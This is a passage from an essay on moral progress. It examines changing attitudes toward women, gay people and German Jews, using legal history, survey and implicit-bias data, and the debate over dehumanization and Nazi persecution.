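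New facts can change the mind of someone who was already fair. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, because they believed that babies barely felt pain and that anaesthetic drugs might kill them. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a randomised trial on premature babies having heart surgery. Those who received a strong painkiller had much smaller stress reactions and fewer complications afterwards. Surgeons changed their practice over the following years, and those who had already been trying to do their best for their patients did not need to become kinder to do so. Slote offers the Greeks this sort of excuse, although a critic in the spirit of Moody-Adams might ask why so many doctors had discounted what they could see in a baby's face.

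A generous person can also give too little weight to one group's interests. The evangelist George Whitefield founded an orphanage in Georgia in 1740, when the colony prohibited slavery. That year he also published a letter rebuking planters elsewhere for treating slaves worse than their dogs. He then campaigned for Georgia to legalise slavery, arguing that "hot countries cannot be cultivated without negroes", and used slave labour to support his orphans. By most measures Whitefield was a kind man, and he knew that slaves could suffer. He needed to give their freedom more weight, and he could have done that without becoming more generous to anyone else.

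A defender of Murdoch could reply that Whitefield's blind spot was a defect of character, because a fully just person would have looked at slaves as carefully as at orphans. That may be true of perfect justice, but if every failure to recognise a group is by definition a failure of character, no evidence could count against the character account. A virtue is normally a disposition that shows up in many situations, so someone who learns to see one group justly but still overlooks all the others has improved in recognition and gained at most a small part of the virtue.

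The accounts differ again when people are taught who matters instead of working it out themselves. Coles had to reject what his family and neighbours took for granted, and he lost money and his home as a result. A child who learns at school today that slavery is wrong reaches the same conclusion without resisting anyone or giving anything up. A society can therefore give due weight to more people than its ancestors did, even if its members are no more attentive or just. Their lack of improvement would show only when they had to judge the claims of a group that nobody had taught them to consider.

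## The changed standing of women and of gay people

Men who denied women the vote had mothers, wives and daughters, and many parents who condemned homosexuality were raising a gay child without knowing it. Lecky's account, in which concern starts in the family and spreads to strangers, therefore fits neither group well. Something other than distance must explain why people did not treat family members they lived with, and often loved, as equals.

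### What a wife lost by marrying

Until the late nineteenth century, an Englishwoman lost most of her legal powers when she married. Under the doctrine of *coverture*, which the jurist William Blackstone set out in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), her legal existence merged into her husband's. Her wages and movable goods became his property, she could not sue or make a contract in her own name, and he had custody of their children. But unmarried women could own property, sue and trade, and a wife regained these powers when her husband died, so English lawyers evidently did not think that women were unable to manage their own affairs.

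A wife never lost her moral standing. She could ask a court to make her husband keep the peace, and if he killed her, he was guilty of murder. But a wife who killed her husband was guilty of petty treason, a crime against a superior, and until 1790 the penalty was burning at the stake. The different penalties are an unusually direct sign that the two lives did not count equally.

Most of what women gained after that was depth, in Ruiz's sense, and it came one interest at a time.

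| Year | Change in England |
|---|---|
| 1839 | Separated mothers could ask a court for custody of children under seven |
| 1870 | Wives could keep their own wages |
| 1882 | Wives could own and control property |
| 1891 | The Court of Appeal ruled that a husband could not lock up his wife to make her live with him |
| 1918 | Women over 30 who met a property qualification could vote |
| 1928 | Women could vote on the same terms as men |
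| 1991 | The House of Lords ruled that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife |

The writer Caroline Norton campaigned for the 1839 act after her husband took away their three sons. She said she accepted women's natural inferiority and wanted only protection from injustice. Parliament could grant her request without giving up the belief that men ranked above women.

The 1991 ruling ended a rule that went back to the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who wrote that a wife consents to sex when she marries and cannot withdraw that consent. Nebraska was the first American state to abolish its version of the rule, in 1976, and Germany made marital rape a crime only in 1997. Buchanan and Powell list nonconsensual sex with one's spouse as an example of proper moralization, in which people rightly come to condemn something they had thought permissible. But people already condemned rape,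 so the judges had to accept only that a wife could refuse sex with her husband.

English law had therefore protected a wife's life while giving no weight to her refusal to have sex with her husband. A single figure for a group's weight, like w in the first section's calculation, doesn't show such differences, because a group can be well inside the moral circle while one of its members' most important interests is given no weight.

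### Why living together did not help

Kant's exception for women rested on the belief that they never mature morally, and Kleingeld calls his arguments for it notoriously weak. In his essay on enlightenment (1784), he wrote that self-appointed guardians frighten most people, including all women, out of thinking for themselves. If so, guardianship could have caused the apparent immaturity that was supposed to justify it. Yet in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he classed all women as passive citizens, who have the protection of the law but no vote. He had heard the opposite view, or could easily have heard it, because his friend Theodor von Hippel, the mayor of Königsberg, had published a book in 1792 that demanded equal civil rights for women.

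In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill made the argument that Kant missed, that nobody can know what women are like by nature because people have only ever seen them in a subordinate position and educated for it. He added that if women were incapable of some profession, no law would be needed to keep them out, since they would fail at it anyway. He also rejected the claim that husbands' legal power over their wives was acceptable because most husbands were kind. Lawmakers have to plan for bad men, he argued, and even the most brutal man could marry.

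Mill thought that intimacy made women's subjection more secure. Slaves or labourers could meet and plan, but each wife lived under the eye of the man who ruled her, usually on closer terms with him than with any other woman. She had strong reasons to please him and few chances to organise with other women. "Men do not want solely the obedience of women, they want their sentiments", Mill wrote. He argued that men had therefore trained girls from childhood to think that submission was part of being good and attractive. On this view, a husband could know his wife well, love her and still find nothing in her behaviour to make him doubt the arrangement. This supports Manne's point that recognising someone's humanity is compatible with keeping her subordinate.

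Mill also thought that justice had to come first and better character would follow, which reverses the order in the character account. He argued that a boy who grows up believing he is superior to every woman, merely because he is male, learns arrogance at home. He expected marriage between equals to teach both sexes better habits, and he saw this as a reason for the reform.

### Winning the vote

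The German philosopher Axel Honneth argues that excluded people win recognition by fighting for it. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), he says that people need love from those close to them, legal respect as holders of equal rights, and esteem for what they contribute to society. Lacking any of these damages a person's sense of self, and when people realise that others like them suffer the same injury, they can form a political movement. Honneth's "recognition" covers more than the moral weight in the recognition account, but his distinctions suit this case because a Victorian wife could be loved by her family and still lack equal legal rights.

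Honneth's theory corrects the idea that people inside the moral circle widen it out of generosity, but it explains less about when a struggle will succeed. Mill presented a petition for women's suffrage in 1866, and the next year the Commons voted 196 to 73 against his proposal to replace "man" with "person" in a bill on voting rights. Women then campaigned for another fifty years.

The final stage of the campaign for women's suffrage in Britain was too fast for men's characters to have changed. A single House of Commons, elected in December 1910, backed a women's suffrage bill by 255 votes to 88 in 1911, rejected a similar one by 222 to 208 in 1912, and accepted the principle by 385 to 55 in 1917. Better recognition of women does not explain these swings well either. In 1912 many MPs were angry about suffragettes breaking windows, and Irish members feared that the issue would bring down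 a government that had promised them home rule. By 1917 the parties were in coalition and had to rewrite the voting rules anyway, because many soldiers had lost their right to vote by moving away from home. Gratitude for women's war work explains only part of the change, since the new law excluded women under 30, who had done much of that work. The same law took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years, which is hard to reconcile with a general growth of fairness.

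Switzerland provides a cleaner test, because men there voted on the question directly. In 1959, 67% of them voted against letting women vote in national elections, but in 1971, 66% voted in favor. Even if a quarter of the electorate had been replaced in between, with every departing voter an opponent and every new one a supporter, support would have risen only from 33% to 58%, so many men must have changed their minds. They had seen women march on the capital in 1969, and they knew that Switzerland's position was an embarrassment in Europe, where almost every other country had let women vote for decades.

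Supporters of the circumstances account can point to changes in what men stood to gain. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt argued in *Women's Liberation* (2009) that a nineteenth-century man wanted power over his own wife but was better off if other men's wives had rights, because those wives included his daughters, the future mothers of his grandchildren. As education became more valuable, it mattered more that mothers could insist on it, so men had more reason to support reform. Some modern evidence suggests that daughters affect men's politics. The economist Ebonya Washington found that, among members of the United States Congress with the same number of children, those with more daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights. But men had always had daughters, so fatherhood can explain the timing of reform only together with something new, such as the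 rising value of schooling or the women's movement.

Legal changes and the vote have not removed older expectations about women. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the automatic association of men with careers and women with family would take at least 134 more years to disappear at the rate measured so far.

### Attitudes to homosexuality since 1973

Americans' attitudes to homosexuality changed much faster than the position of wives did, and surveys recorded the change as it happened. In the General Social Survey's *homosex* question, respondents say whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. The figures below are unweighted percentages that exclude anyone who did not choose one of these four answers.

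| Year | Always wrong | Not wrong at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 74% | 11% |
| 1987 | 78% | 12% |
| 1990 | 76% | 13% |
| 2000 | 59% | 29% |
| 2010 | 45% | 42% |
| 2018 | 33% | 57% |
| 2021 | 27% | 62% |
| 2022 | 29% | 61% |

American opinion of gay relationships hardly changed for seventeen years, then changed greatly over the next thirty. Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and has since fallen to 65%, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). The share of Americans who think gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, fell to 64% in 2023, and was 62% in May 2026.

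A society's opinions can change because older generations die and younger ones replace them, or because individuals change their minds. Sociologists separate the two by following people born in the same years from one survey to the next, as Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) do in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes*. If replacement is the only cause, each birth group keeps its opinions and the average changes because the mix of groups does. Adults' opinions on most issues are fairly stable, and replacement is slow. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, finds that opinion on same-sex marriage changed unusually quickly.

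Keleher and Smith found substantial effects of both processes in data up to 2004, and the sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed about two-thirds of the change in opinion on same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006 to people changing their minds. A rough check also suggests that many people changed their minds. Everyone who was 55 or older in 2025 was about 20 or older in 1990, when only 13% of adults thought same-sex relations were not wrong at all. Yet 57% of this age group told Gallup (2025) that such relations were morally acceptable. The questions differ, and young adults in 1990 were more tolerant than their parents, but neither fact could explain so large a gap.

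These were largely the same adults, so inborn nature cannot have been responsible. A general improvement in acquired character is also an unlikely cause, because acquired character forms mostly in childhood. Nor did Americans simply become less strict. Downey reports in *Sexual morality* that nearly everyone still condemns extramarital sex, and that the proportion has barely changed in more than fifty years. Downey (2023) estimates that falling religious affiliation contributed only modestly to the decline in homophobia.

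### Comparing gay people with other stigmatized groups

If Americans had become fairer or kinder in general, their prejudices against different groups should have declined at about the same rate. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have tested this with data from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers measure their own biases. Their first study, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2019), analysed 4.4 million tests. The latest, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026), covers about 9.5 million American respondents from 2007 to 2024.

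The website measures explicit bias by having people rate their preference between two groups from −3 to +3, where 0 means no preference. It measures implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test. In one round, for example, people press one key for straight people and good words, and another for gay people and bad words. Another round reverses the pairings. People who sort faster when "straight" goes with "good" presumably associate the two more strongly. The score is the difference in average speed between the rounds divided by the spread of the person's response times, so 0 means no bias.

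| Less favoured group | Implicit bias, 2007 | Implicit bias, 2024 | Explicit bias, 2007 | Explicit bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Black people | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Dark-skinned people | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Old people | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Disabled people | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Fat people | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

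Implicit bias against gay people fell by 61%, while bias against old people stayed the same and bias against disabled and fat people grew slightly. A general improvement in character would not have had such uneven effects. The earlier data also support this conclusion. Pacific Standard's *Americans Are Becoming Less Racist and Homophobic, According to New Research* reports that between 2007 and 2016 the change in attitudes to race was largely generational, whereas attitudes to sexuality relaxed in the population as a whole.

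The explicit figures are more compatible with the character account, because bias fell for all six groups. Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair (2025) found that explicit bias also declined in 33 countries between 2009 and 2019, for all five groups they studied. In the American data, explicit bias fell by 0.17 points against old people and 0.31 against fat people, compared with 0.53 against gay people. If one of the two smaller falls measures a general trend towards fairness, that trend could account for about a third (using age) or somewhat more than half (using weight) of the fall in explicit bias against gay people. But people may also have become more reluctant to admit to any prejudice, and the flat implicit scores for age and disability suggest that this explains at least part of the decline.

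The volunteers are younger, more liberal and better educated than typical Americans, and two-thirds are women. Charlesworth and colleagues reweighted each month's sample to keep its make-up constant, and they found similar trends among people taking the test for the first time. These checks make the trends more reliable than the levels, but they cannot rule out changes in the kind of person who visits such a website.

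### The reversal since 2020

All of these biases have grown a little since 2021. If the earlier trend had continued, implicit bias against gay people would have fallen by another 44% by the end of 2024. Instead it rose by 9%, which is small in absolute terms, about 0.01 points after a fall of 0.19. Conservatives' explicit preference for straight people rose from 0.82 to 1.11, while liberals' slight preference for gay people grew. In Gallup's polls, Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democratic support stayed at 87%.

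Republicans' characters cannot have deteriorated that much in four years. Some of the shift may come from changes in who calls themselves a Republican. But party leaders had also turned against diversity programmes and transgender rights, and Charlesworth and colleagues suspect that such rhetoric made hostility seem normal again. If they are right, some of the earlier acceptance depended on what people thought others around them approved of, which supports the circumstances account. Most of that acceptance has survived so far. The share who find same-sex relations acceptable is now 62%, still well above the 54% Gallup recorded in 2012.

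Implicit bias against gay people changed most among the youngest respondents, rising from almost none in 2021 (0.02) to some in 2024 (0.07). Because people soon leave the youngest age group, this mainly compares one set of teenagers with the next, so the rise could have happened with few individuals changing their minds. But it means that generational replacement no longer guarantees further progress.

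### What happens when people come out

In *A Better Ape* (2022), the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell propose an explanation for why attitudes toward gay people changed so quickly. May summarizes their argument in *Moral Progress for Better Apes*. Sexual orientation is fairly easy to hide, and gay children are born into every kind of family, so straight people had come to love and respect gay relatives, friends and pastors without knowing they were gay. When these people came out, those who condemned homosexuality had to reconcile that view with their love for someone gay. They could reject that person, accept gay people generally, or find some relevant difference between that person and other gay people. Many became accepting, which made it safer for others to come out, and this in turn led to more acceptance.

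The figures fit this explanation. NORC's *Acceptance for Gay and Lesbian People Grows in the U.S.* (2024) repeated a 1985 survey. Only one in four Americans knew someone who was gay or lesbian in 1985, but most did by 2024. The share who would be very upset if their child were gay fell from 64% to 14%. People with LGBTQ+ acquaintances were also more accepting, but this may be because gay people were more willing to come out to tolerant friends.

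The evidence that contact changes minds is mixed. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and found that contact between groups generally went with less prejudice, most strongly for contact with gay men and lesbians, but most of the studies were not experiments. A well-known experiment published in *Science* in 2014 seemed to show that a short doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser won lasting support for same-sex marriage. The journal retracted it five months later, after other researchers found signs that the data were invented. Two of those researchers, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then ran their own experiment in Miami on attitudes to transgender people. Conversations of about ten minutes, in which canvassers asked voters to recall being judged for being different, reduced prejudice for at least three months. They worked whether or not the canvasser was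 transgender, so the effect apparently came from the conversation rather than from meeting a member of the group.

Contact can also increase hostility. The political scientist Ryan Enos paid pairs of Spanish speakers to wait at commuter railway stations near Boston, and within days the regular passengers had become more hostile to immigration. May adds that black and white people mix more in Alabama than in California, with no less racism. He thinks that mutual trust and respect matter more than proximity. One of his examples is Megan Phelps-Roper, who belonged to a church notorious for picketing funerals with anti-gay signs. She changed her views after strangers on Twitter argued with her kindly.

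His suggestion also helps explain why intimacy did so much for the standing of gay people and so little for that of women. A gay man's parents had usually raised him as the equal of his brothers, and his friends had treated him as one of themselves. When he came out, they had to decide whether to take that status away. A wife had never had equal status with her husband, who had known from the start that she was a woman and had learned to treat women as unequal long before he met her.

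### Recognition or demoralization

Alternatively, perhaps straight people only stopped thinking that gay sex was wrong, without giving gay people more moral weight. Buchanan and Powell count the change as demoralization, which need not involve any expansion of the moral circle.

The calculation in the first section can represent this difference, with k as what a person gives up by not doing a harm. Suppose an employer would get a practical benefit worth 5 from dismissing a gay teacher, and another 10 from doing what he thinks decency requires, so k is 15. His concern for the teacher is worth only 10, so he dismisses him. If he stops believing homosexuality is wrong, k falls to 5 and he keeps the teacher on. He is no kinder than before, and he gives gay people's interests no more weight.

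Sauer thinks the decisive change was a decline in disgust. He says that strong feelings of disgust supported hostility to gay people, and that growing sympathy or inclusiveness hardly helped to end discrimination against them. He argues that disgust is a better target for reformers than empathy, which is weak, favours people close to us and is hard to extend. What disgusts people varies enormously between cultures, and whole societies can lose a particular disgust quickly, without their members having to make any new sacrifice.

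People once openly treated disgust as a good reason to outlaw sex between men. In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing private sex between consenting men. The judge Patrick Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture that a society may punish what its ordinary members find deeply disgusting, even when it harms nobody. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that people's revulsion does not show that an act is wrong. Parliament adopted the committee's recommendation for England and Wales in 1967, although most people there still disapproved of homosexuality. A person can accept Hart's argument without feeling any less disgust. That may be one reason why Americans' implicit bias against gay people has fallen less than their explicit bias, though the test of implicit bias measures associations in general, not disgust in particular.

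Demoralization explains well why attitudes to adultery have not changed. Adultery usually has a victim, so people who stop treating revulsion as a reason can still object to it. But Sauer's theory does not explain the timing. If disgust is so easily changed, it is odd that attitudes to homosexuality stayed the same from 1973 to 1990, when gay activists had already been campaigning openly for years. Something else must have started the change, most likely the spread of coming out. Sauer also gives no measurements to show that sympathy played only a small part, and the fall in the number of parents who would be very upset by a gay child suggests that it played a larger one.

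Survey questions about rights show that people can respect gay people without approving of gay sex. Since the 1970s the General Social Survey has also asked whether "a man who admits that he is a homosexual" should be allowed to make a speech, teach in a college or have his book in the public library. Downey's *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia* lists these questions with the one on sexual relations. By 1990 roughly three-quarters of Americans would have let such a man speak, and about three-quarters thought gay sex was always wrong, so at least half must have held both opinions. These people had granted gay people one of the rights of an equal citizen before they changed their minds about gay sex. Even in NORC's 2024 survey, eight in ten Americans approved of gay, lesbian and bisexual people living as they wished, but only about two-thirds had no problem with same-sex relations.

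Marriage is the hardest part of the change to describe as demoralization. A state can stop condemning gay couples by leaving them alone, but when it marries them, it gives their relationships the same rights and honour as everyone else's, which is closer to what Honneth means by respect and esteem. Campaigners asked for this, and in several American states they rejected civil unions that offered most of the same legal benefits under another name.

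## Nazi Germany and the people who rescued Jews

German Jews were equal citizens in January 1933, but by the end of 1941 the state was deporting them to be shot. They lost everything they had gained, whereas gay Americans have kept most of their earlier gain in acceptance despite a decline since 2021.

Jews had had full legal equality throughout Germany since 1871. About half a million lived there in 1933, less than 1% of the population. About 100,000 German Jews had served in the First World War, and 12,000 of them had died. More than a quarter of Jews who married chose a non-Jewish partner. But other Germans had never fully treated them as equals. The Prussian army appointed no Jewish reserve officers between 1885 and 1914, and in 1916 it counted its Jewish soldiers to check a rumour that they were avoiding the front.

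| Year | What the Nazi regime did to German Jews |
|---|---|
| 1933 | Organised a one-day boycott of Jewish shops, dismissed most Jewish civil servants (sparing many war veterans until 1935) and limited the number of Jewish pupils |
| 1935 | Took away their full citizenship and banned marriage and sex between Jews and other Germans |
| 1938 | Stopped Jewish doctors and lawyers from practising, sent about 30,000 men to concentration camps after the pogrom of November, and expelled Jewish children from state schools |
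| 1939 | Forced Jews to add "Israel" or "Sara" to their names and ended their protection as tenants |
| 1941 | Made everyone aged six or over wear a yellow star, began deportations to the east, and took the citizenship and property of those it deported |

More than half of Germany's Jews had emigrated by October 1941, when the Nazi government banned Jews from leaving. It murdered most of the roughly 160,000 who remained.

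### What changed in eight years

People's inborn nature cannot have changed between 1933 and 1941. A new generation with worse habits cannot explain the reversal either, because most of the adults of 1941 were already adults in 1933.

Many Germans objected when the Nazi regime attacked people or symbols they cared about. If their decency had been shallow and had given way as soon as the state stopped supporting it, they should have been as indifferent to these attacks as to the persecution of Jews. In 1936 Catholics in Oldenburg forced officials to withdraw an order removing crucifixes from schools. In August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the bishop of Münster, preached against the killing of disabled patients. Copies of his sermon spread across the country, and Hitler halted the main killing programme three weeks later, though staff went on killing patients by less visible means. No German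 bishop preached like that against the deportation of the Jews, which began that October.

Fear is part of the explanation. From October 1941, a German who was friendly to a Jew in public risked three months in a concentration camp. Bernhard Lichtenberg, a Berlin priest who prayed aloud for the Jews, died in custody in 1943. But Galen was also at risk, and the regime left him alone because so many Catholics supported him. The danger of protesting for a group therefore depended partly on how many other people cared about it.

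People could also gain from the persecution of Jews, for example by filling the posts of dismissed professors and doctors. The historian Frank Bajohr found that about 100,000 people in and around Hamburg bought goods that the state had taken from Jews, often at public auctions.

Germans may never have given Jews much recognition, so it is less clear how much they withdrew. In 1928 only 2.6% of voters chose the Nazis. William Sheridan Allen, who studied one small town in detail, concluded that its people became antisemitic because they were drawn to Nazism, not the other way round. Ian Kershaw, who wrote that "the road to Auschwitz was built by hate, but paved with indifference," found little fanatical hatred in reports on public opinion in Bavaria.

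People made exceptions for Jews they knew. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, complained to his generals in 1943 that every German had one decent Jew he wanted to spare. That year, the non-Jewish wives of Jewish men under arrest in Berlin held the only large public protest in Germany on behalf of Jews. The most likely explanation is that most Germans thought Jews in general mattered enough to be treated decently when this required no sacrifice, but not enough to keep doing so when it required a large one.

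### Inclusion as a luxury

Buchanan and Powell's theory of why moral gains of this kind can disappear starts with the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water while developing. Armour slows the flea down and uses energy, so it is worth having only where there are predators. Biologists call a trait *adaptively plastic* if it develops differently in different surroundings because this helped the organism's ancestors.

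Buchanan and Powell argue that hostility to outsiders is plastic in this way. People develop it when they detect signs that, in the distant past, accompanied attack, exploitation, competition for resources or infection by other groups. Like armour, hostility has drawbacks, because a group that distrusts its neighbours loses trade, marriages and allies. Early humans who could be hostile in dangerous conditions and friendly in safe ones would therefore have done better than those who were always hostile. Buchanan and Powell add that a dial may be a better image than a switch, since a morality can be inclusive in some respects and exclusive in others.

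They also expect many false alarms. Suppose, to invent some figures, that trusting a dangerous stranger costs 100 and shunning a harmless one costs 5. If p is the chance that a stranger is dangerous, it pays to shun him whenever

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 5

This holds for any p above 5/105, or about 5%. A mind that evolved under such conditions would treat many almost certainly harmless people as enemies. Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that people judge outsiders in this lopsided way, readily concluding that a whole group is violent because one member is, but not that it is generous because one member is.

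People also learn about danger from one another, which spares them from having to discover it themselves but lets anyone they trust raise a false alarm. Buchanan and Powell use Nazi Germany as one of their main examples. Propaganda described Jews as a bacillus and as plague-carrying rats, which suggested disease, one of the ancient threats. A manual told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Leaders also claimed that nations were in an unavoidable struggle in which the losers would die out, which would make striking first seem reasonable to anyone who believed it.

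Buchanan and Powell conclude that inclusive morality is a luxury good, which will be widespread and stable only where people are fairly safe from violence, disease and scarcity, and know it.

The theory fits Germany only in part. About six million Germans were out of work in early 1932, and the Nazis got their best result in a free election that July. But persecution then grew worse while the economy recovered, and by the time of the November 1938 pogrom, employers were short of workers. The United States also suffered mass unemployment, but American Jews kept their citizenship. Hardship may have helped the Nazis into office, but what happened afterwards depended on false alarms, and therefore on who controlled the schools, the newspapers and the police.

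The comparison with water fleas also has trouble explaining older Germans. If people are like water fleas, childhood conditions should matter most, but most of the adults of 1938 had grown up when Jews were legally equal. Childhood clearly did matter for younger Germans. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) analysed surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that committed antisemites were two to three times as common among people who grew up under the Nazis as in the whole population. The effect was strongest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. Older Germans must have changed for some other reason, unless adults can also adjust to their conditions. Buchanan and Powell say that groups could adjust within a generation as well as between generations, but the comparison with water fleas explains less if adults can adjust freely.

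Kim Sterelny accepts that moral thinking is flexible but explains the flexibility differently. In *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?* (2019), he objects that Buchanan and Powell assume more inclusion is better. Someone who thinks that obligations come only from particular relationships, such as kinship or citizenship, would disagree, and Sterelny argues that Buchanan and Powell have no account of the natural facts that would make such a person wrong. In *Reply to Comments* (2019), Buchanan and Powell concede some points to their critics but deny that any undermines their book's core thesis. In the book, they claim only that rejecting extreme exclusion is uncontroversially progress, and they warn that greater inclusion is not always better. This is a fair answer in the German case, because the Jews were the fellow citizens, comrades and sometimes spouses of the people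 who abandoned them, so even someone who believes only in special obligations must call their treatment a regression.

Other critics question the theory's account of prehistory. Lewens (2019), in *The Progress of Moral Evolution*, finds tensions in how it uses the ancestral environment, and Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, thinks it assumes too much innate structure. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, a summary of his next book, now says that there was no single ancestral environment and that the pressure towards tribalism varied by time and place. He adds that ideologies can turn these old tribal reactions against groups inside a society, as happened to German Jews.

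Sauer raises a more practical objection in *Butchering Benevolence*, arguing that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to conservatives who think human nature limits inclusion. If inclusion lasts only in good times, it will fail when vulnerable people need it most.

It is also hard to say what would refute the theory. Buchanan and Powell reply that falsifiability is no longer the main standard for judging theories, and that theirs is useful because it unites many separate findings. But if the only evidence that people felt threatened is that they became hostile, the theory cannot explain the hostility. It needs an independent measure of perceived threat, and research on propaganda has begun to supply one.

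### Whether killers stopped seeing human beings

Buchanan and Powell call dehumanizing language a backhanded tribute to moral progress. If most people did not think that people deserve consideration simply for being human, nobody would need to persuade them that some people are subhuman. On this view, comparing Jews to rats removed an inhibition that would otherwise have prevented murder.

The psychologist Harriet Over disputes this in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019). She argues first that even in the most extreme cases, persecutors do not treat their victims as they treat animals or objects. Her second argument is that persecutors deny their victims some human qualities but attribute others to them. Nazi propaganda, for example, often presented Jews as cunning plotters. Over also doubts that dehumanization causes harm. Her first argument is close to the one Manne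 makes about humiliation, and Smith would answer it by saying that persecutors hold contradictory beliefs.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, reply that Over attacks a straw man and ignores much of the evidence. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, agree with some of her points but think she exaggerates what researchers claim. Few researchers say that persecutors literally mistake people for rats. Most study milder beliefs, for example that outsiders feel less than we do.

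Experiments suggest that such beliefs matter for some kinds of violence. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) distinguish harming people to get something from harming them because they seem to deserve it. They measured dehumanization by how capable participants thought the victims were of planning, suffering, loving and hating.

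In the first experiment, with 187 people, those who saw less humanity in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more willing to approve of sweatshops and animal testing (a correlation of −0.39). Views about the humanity of murderers and enemy soldiers were unrelated to support for executing or killing them (−0.01). The second experiment asked only about drone strikes and varied the victims. People who saw less humanity in the Iraqi civilians who would die were more likely to support the strikes (−0.34), but people who saw less humanity in terrorists were not (0.11).

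In a third experiment, designed to test cause and effect, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or to punish him for recruiting poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was called John and was ambitious, imaginative, high-strung and insecure. The personal details reduced average willingness to hurt him from 4.64 to 3.90 when the motive was money, but made no difference when it was punishment (4.04 and 4.13). In the later experiments, people who imagined hurting a stranger for money came to see him as less human, while those who imagined punishing someone with few human qualities came to see him as more human.

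The third experiment is weaker evidence than it first looks. The details had a statistically significant effect in one condition and no significant effect in the other, but the difference between the conditions was only marginally significant (P = 0.086). The experiment also involved imagining a broken thumb, which is very different from genocide. Still, the distinction is useful here because the Nazi regime harmed Jews for both kinds of reason. It robbed them and worked them to death, which was profitable, and it told the men who shot them that they were defending Germany against a guilty enemy.

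Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, looked for dehumanization in Nazi propaganda. They took every passage about Jews, roughly 57,000 words, from 140 items in an online archive, dated from 1927 to 1945 and translated into English. They used a program to count words for *experience*, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and for *agency*, such as "plan" and "think". If dehumanization prepares people for murder, such words should become rarer before the killing began, which they date to July 1941.

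Experience words did become rarer, by about 0.004 percentage points a month, or six or seven fewer per thousand words over nearly fourteen years. Agency words showed no trend. In passages from the same items that were not about Jews, both kinds of word became more common, so the decline did not come from a general change in style. After July 1941 agency words about Jews increased, especially those suggesting evil plans. Words for disease, purity and death had become more common before the killing, and words for threat were more common after it started. This gives some independent support to Buchanan and Powell, since disease and threat are the cues their theory predicts.

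These results could reconcile the two sides. The propagandists first presented Jews as having hardly any feelings, and later as clever and guilty, which is how Rai and colleagues would expect people to see someone they want to punish. But the evidence is thin. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, most of the missing months came before the killing began, and a single person selected the passages. Landry and colleagues call their findings suggestive. They also measured what propagandists wrote, which may differ from what killers believed.

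Animal insults may also work by attributing human faults to their targets. A person who calls someone a snake, for example, usually means that he is treacherous. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* attributes the effect of such words to how undesirable they make the victims seem. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reaches a similar conclusion about punishment. If that is right, Nazi propaganda worked by making Jews seem wicked, and its readers could still think of them as human.

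Some killers may come to see their victims as less than human only after the killing, to justify it. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (2025) finds that people deny human emotions to their own group's victims less often than psychologists have assumed. It does not rule out other forms of dehumanization, and notes that perpetrators sometimes describe their victims in interviews as less than human.

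The historian Christopher Browning studied one group of killers in *Ordinary Men* (1992), using statements they gave to prosecutors in the 1960s. In July 1942 a battalion of middle-aged reserve policemen from Hamburg was ordered to shoot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander, who was in tears, let men withdraw if they felt unable to do it. About a dozen of nearly 500 did so at once, and others slipped away later. Many of those who went on shooting were sick or got drunk, which suggests that they didn't see their victims as vermin. One policeman, a tailor, talked to a mother and daughter he was supposed to shoot, learned that they were Germans from Kassel, and refused to continue. He had presumably known that his earlier victims were human, but he stopped because these two came from his own country.

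### Rescuers and people who did not help

Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial, has honoured more than 28,000 people who risked their lives to save Jews without asking for payment. They were a tiny minority, and they passed the hardest test in the first section by helping when it was dangerous and illegal. In occupied Poland, the Germans could execute a whole family for hiding a Jew.

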